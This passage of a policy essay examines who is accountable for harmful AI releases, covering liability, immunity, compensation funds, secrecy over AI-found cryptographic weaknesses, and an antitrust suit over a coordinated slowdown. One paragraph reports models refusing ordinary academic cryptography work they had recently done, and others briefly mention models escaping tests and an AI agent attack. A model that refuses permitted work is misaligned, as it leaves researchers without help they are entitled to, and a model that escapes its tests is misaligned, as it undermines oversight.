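Participation doesn't guarantee accountability either. A thousand citizens chosen by lot could write a model's rules and then disband. If the rules did harm, nobody could dismiss those citizens or vote them out.

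### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Blaming the person at the top may punish someone who knew nothing about the mistake, while blaming the whole organisation lets every individual avoid responsibility. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by asking whether each had contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

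Voting lets many participants excuse themselves by saying, truthfully, that their own vote made no difference. Under MacAskill's rule for major decisions, the United States and at least five of its eight allies have to agree. If six allies join the United States in voting to release a model, the vote would still have passed with one fewer ally, so each of the six can use this excuse. Thompson did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway. Each of the six chose to help approve the model and could have voted no.

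When an institution has several kinds of sponsor, each has more ways to avoid blame. Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed an agency supported jointly by the United Nations and the IEEE, an association of engineers, and by a coalition of governments and companies. The design includes mechanisms for democratic accountability, but Bullock lists their limitations among ten challenges the agency would face. If the agency's AI did serious harm, the engineers who certified it and the governments that approved it could blame each other.

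### One harmful release under three arrangements

Suppose a model goes on sale even though testers have warned that people might get around its refusals. Criminals use it to shut down water-treatment plants in Peru, which had no vote on the release. Contaminated water kills 300 people, and the damage comes to $2 billion.

| Who approved the release | Whom could the victims sue? | Who could lose a job? | Whom could voters remove? |
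|---|---|---|---|
| The company and its board | The developer | The chief executive and directors | Nobody |
| The company and a US regulator | The developer, unless the licence protects it | The same people and the head of the regulator | The president and members of Congress |
| Nine governments in an international organisation | Perhaps a contractor, but rarely the organisation or its members | The project's managers and the nine delegates | Nine governments, each by its own voters |

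The victims have their best chance of compensation if the company made the decision, but even then their chances are not good. If they sued in California, the company would argue that criminals caused the deaths and that the case belonged in Peru. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, a federal judge in New York sent the victims' lawsuits to India. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, which many survivors considered far too little.

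Shareholders could also sue the directors. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Damages in such cases go to the company, so a suit could punish careless directors without helping anyone in Peru.

A licence adds officials whom Congress can question and the president can dismiss, but victims could rarely sue them. In 1984, in a case about a fatal fire on a Brazilian airliner, the US Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue the government for negligently certifying an aircraft. The law that lets people sue the US government also excludes claims that arise abroad. A licence might also protect the developer. In 2008 the Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe,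 because Congress had written that protection into the statute. Congress could avoid this result for AI by stating that a licence is no defence.

The victims would be worst off if an international organisation had approved the release. Such an organisation is a separate legal person, and its members usually don't owe its debts. The International Tin Council, which tried to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989, Britain's highest court ruled that the creditors could not collect from the member governments.

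Inside the AI project, the contractor would say it had trained the model to the members' specification, and the delegates would say the testers had found the risk small. Voters in nine countries could punish their governments at the next election, but few people choose a government based on its vote on one AI model, and Peruvians could not vote in any of those elections.

### Immunity and its limits

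International organisations also have immunity, so courts cannot hear most cases against them. Immunity is useful because it protects the other members from the host country. If half of a joint project's data centres were in the United States and it had no immunity, American judges could order it to release or withdraw a model, whatever its members had decided. But immunity also means that people injured by the project usually cannot sue it.

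The US Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation, an arm of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington, where it is based, over damage to their air, water and fishing grounds. Lower courts dismissed the case because they read a 1945 law as giving international organisations almost complete immunity.

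The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. The 1945 law gives these organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, and since 1976 foreign governments have had no immunity for commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The villagers still received nothing from the lawsuit, because an appeals court decided in 2021 that the conduct behind their claim took place mainly in India.

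Selling access to a model from a data centre in Texas might have a stronger connection to the United States than lending money for a power plant in Gujarat. But the Supreme Court noted that an organisation's founding treaty can grant more immunity than the 1945 law does, and the founders of an AI project would have strong reason to ask for it.

The United Nations has that broader immunity, and used it after its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010. Sewage from a camp of Nepalese troops entered a river system that many Haitians drank from. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and sickened about 800,000. A 1946 treaty protects the UN from every legal process unless it waives its immunity, but also requires it to offer another way to settle private claims. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, which the UN never set up.

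In 2013 the UN rejected the claims of 5,000 cholera victims in Haiti as "not receivable". An American appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune even if it had failed to offer the victims another way to settle their claims. Ban Ki-moon, the secretary-general, apologised that December and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and by 2020 governments had given about 5% of the money. An AI project that promised in its treaty to compensate victims, but left the details for later, could easily fail to compensate them too.

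### Remedies and their costs

The members could start by naming the officer responsible for each part of a release. British banks have had to do this for their senior managers since 2016. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before a change of computer systems that locked many customers out of their accounts. The supplier's part in the failure did not excuse him. In the Peruvian case, one named officer would have had to certify that the developer had dealt with the testers' warning. However, officers who fear punishment refuse too many releases. The members might also use a junior official as a scapegoat, so the officer needs the power to delay the release.

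Recorded votes with written reasons would make it harder for delegates to claim ignorance. If Canada's delegate wrote that the testers' warning was unconvincing, the Canadian parliament could ask why. Delegates may respond by writing vague reasons or trying to please voters at home, and detailed reasons could reveal how to misuse the model. The project could publish the votes immediately and the sensitive reasons some years later.

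Waiving immunity would let the victims sue, but waiving it completely would bring back the danger of control by the host country's courts. The founders could instead waive immunity only for claims of death, injury and property damage, and send those claims to a tribunal in a neutral country. The tribunal could award money but could not order a release or a shutdown. Members would still have to pay for lawyers and for some claims without merit.

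A compensation fund would pay victims sooner and spare them from proving which delegate was careless. But if the project earned $20 million a day and paid 2% into the fund, the fund would grow by $146 million a year and take almost 14 years to cover the $2 billion in Peru. Until then, the members would have to guarantee the rest. If the founders divided the whole $2 billion in proportion to their equity, the United States would owe about $1.55 billion and each ally about $56 million.

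Space law provides a precedent in a 1972 convention, which requires a country that launches a satellite to pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. If an international organisation launches the satellite and fails to pay within six months, the injured country can claim the full amount from any one member. A similar rule for an AI project might deter New Zealand from joining unless the treaty limited each member's liability to its share.

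An independent inspector could investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. The International Finance Corporation already had an ombudsman, who found serious failings in the corporation's supervision of the Gujarat plant but had no power to make it compensate anyone, so the villagers went to court. An AI project's inspector should therefore be able to order payments from the fund. The inspector would also need access to test results and deliberations, which would make the inspector another target for spies.

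National parliaments could also recall delegates who voted badly. Denmark's parliament gives ministers a mandate before they negotiate important European Union laws, and a minister who ignores it risks losing the parliament's support. If all nine parliaments set mandates before each AI release, decisions would take longer and delegates would have less room to compromise. A right to recall delegates afterwards would cause less delay. It would not help people in Peru, who would have to rely on the fund and the tribunal.

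### Secrecy and the encryption discoveries

Some decisions about AI are dangerous to explain in public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

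The case for keeping the methods secret is strong. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to move to newer standards based on different mathematics. Criminals who had the methods could attack anyone who had not yet moved. The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They argue that finding such flaws early gives defenders time to act. Confusion can also do damage, since a week of conflicting warnings had already rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

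The government's part in these decisions is harder to defend. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the Trump administration had discussed the problem privately since the summer, and that the administration asked the companies to pause this work. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputes that it asked for a pause.

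VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he regards the cooperation over encryption as sensible. If his account is right, the United States already in effect licenses frontier models, but without a published standard, published reasons or a right of appeal. Voters cannot punish officials for wrongly blocking or approving a model if they never learn about the decision.

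Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award for her work in the field, supports holding back dangerous findings while defenders prepare, but not slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open review, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

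In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) reports that frontier models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work that the same models would have done weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the restrictions could give the NSA the power to stifle independent cryptography research, a power it has sought at various points for half a century. The academics who lose access have no obvious place to appeal.

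The methods can stay secret without hiding who decided what. If the companies found a weakness in July, for example, a bank that first heard of it in December lost five months it could have used to start switching encryption. There may have been good reasons to wait, but nobody can judge them without the dates. The congressional intelligence committees could examine the full record now and publish the dates once most users had switched. Since 2017 the US government has had public rules for deciding whether to reveal software flaws its agencies find. Similar rules for AI developers could specify who takes part, how long they may wait and when they must warn other governments, whose citizens rely on the same encryption.

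### The lawsuit over slowing down

Companies that share decisions can also escape accountability, because customers can no longer punish one by moving to a rival. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

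The plaintiffs rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly supported his proposals. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

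The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down by itself or asks Congress for regulation. On that view, Anthropic's six-week training delay would be lawful if it acted alone but illegal if four companies agreed on it. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could escape human control, and argues that this is why private deals between powerful companies should not settle how to make it safe. The plaintiffs have a helpful precedent from 1978, when the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the defence that competition would produce unsafe structures.

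The companies can argue that four executives' public support for an idea is not an agreement to carry it out. American antitrust law requires an agreement, and it generally lets competitors lobby the government together. The companies also have a serious reason to coordinate. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer that slowed down alone would lose customers without stopping its rivals from building such agents.

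Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The request seems to have grown since then, or the companies want different things. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption needs much closer supervision than a waiver that lets engineers compare how their models escaped from tests, because it would let companies agree on what customers may buy.

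The Trump administration accuses the leading companies of "moat-digging", meaning that they want to protect their position from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they accept that safety talks should take place under a proper structure. These suspicions are reasonable, but an administration that also rejects regulation leaves the companies with no approved way to slow down together.

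Existing law may already give rival AI companies room to cooperate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several established routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies.

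A similar agreement for AI could cover incidents, test methods and waiting periods before new models are used, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. A government lawyer would attend each meeting, and the companies would publish minutes with dangerous details removed. The agreement would expire after a year unless officials renewed it and gave written reasons, and one named official would have to defend the agreement before Congress. A subscriber who thought the companies had slowed down too much could then challenge a public decision, instead of having to use a day of social media posts to prove that the companies had privately agreed to slow down.
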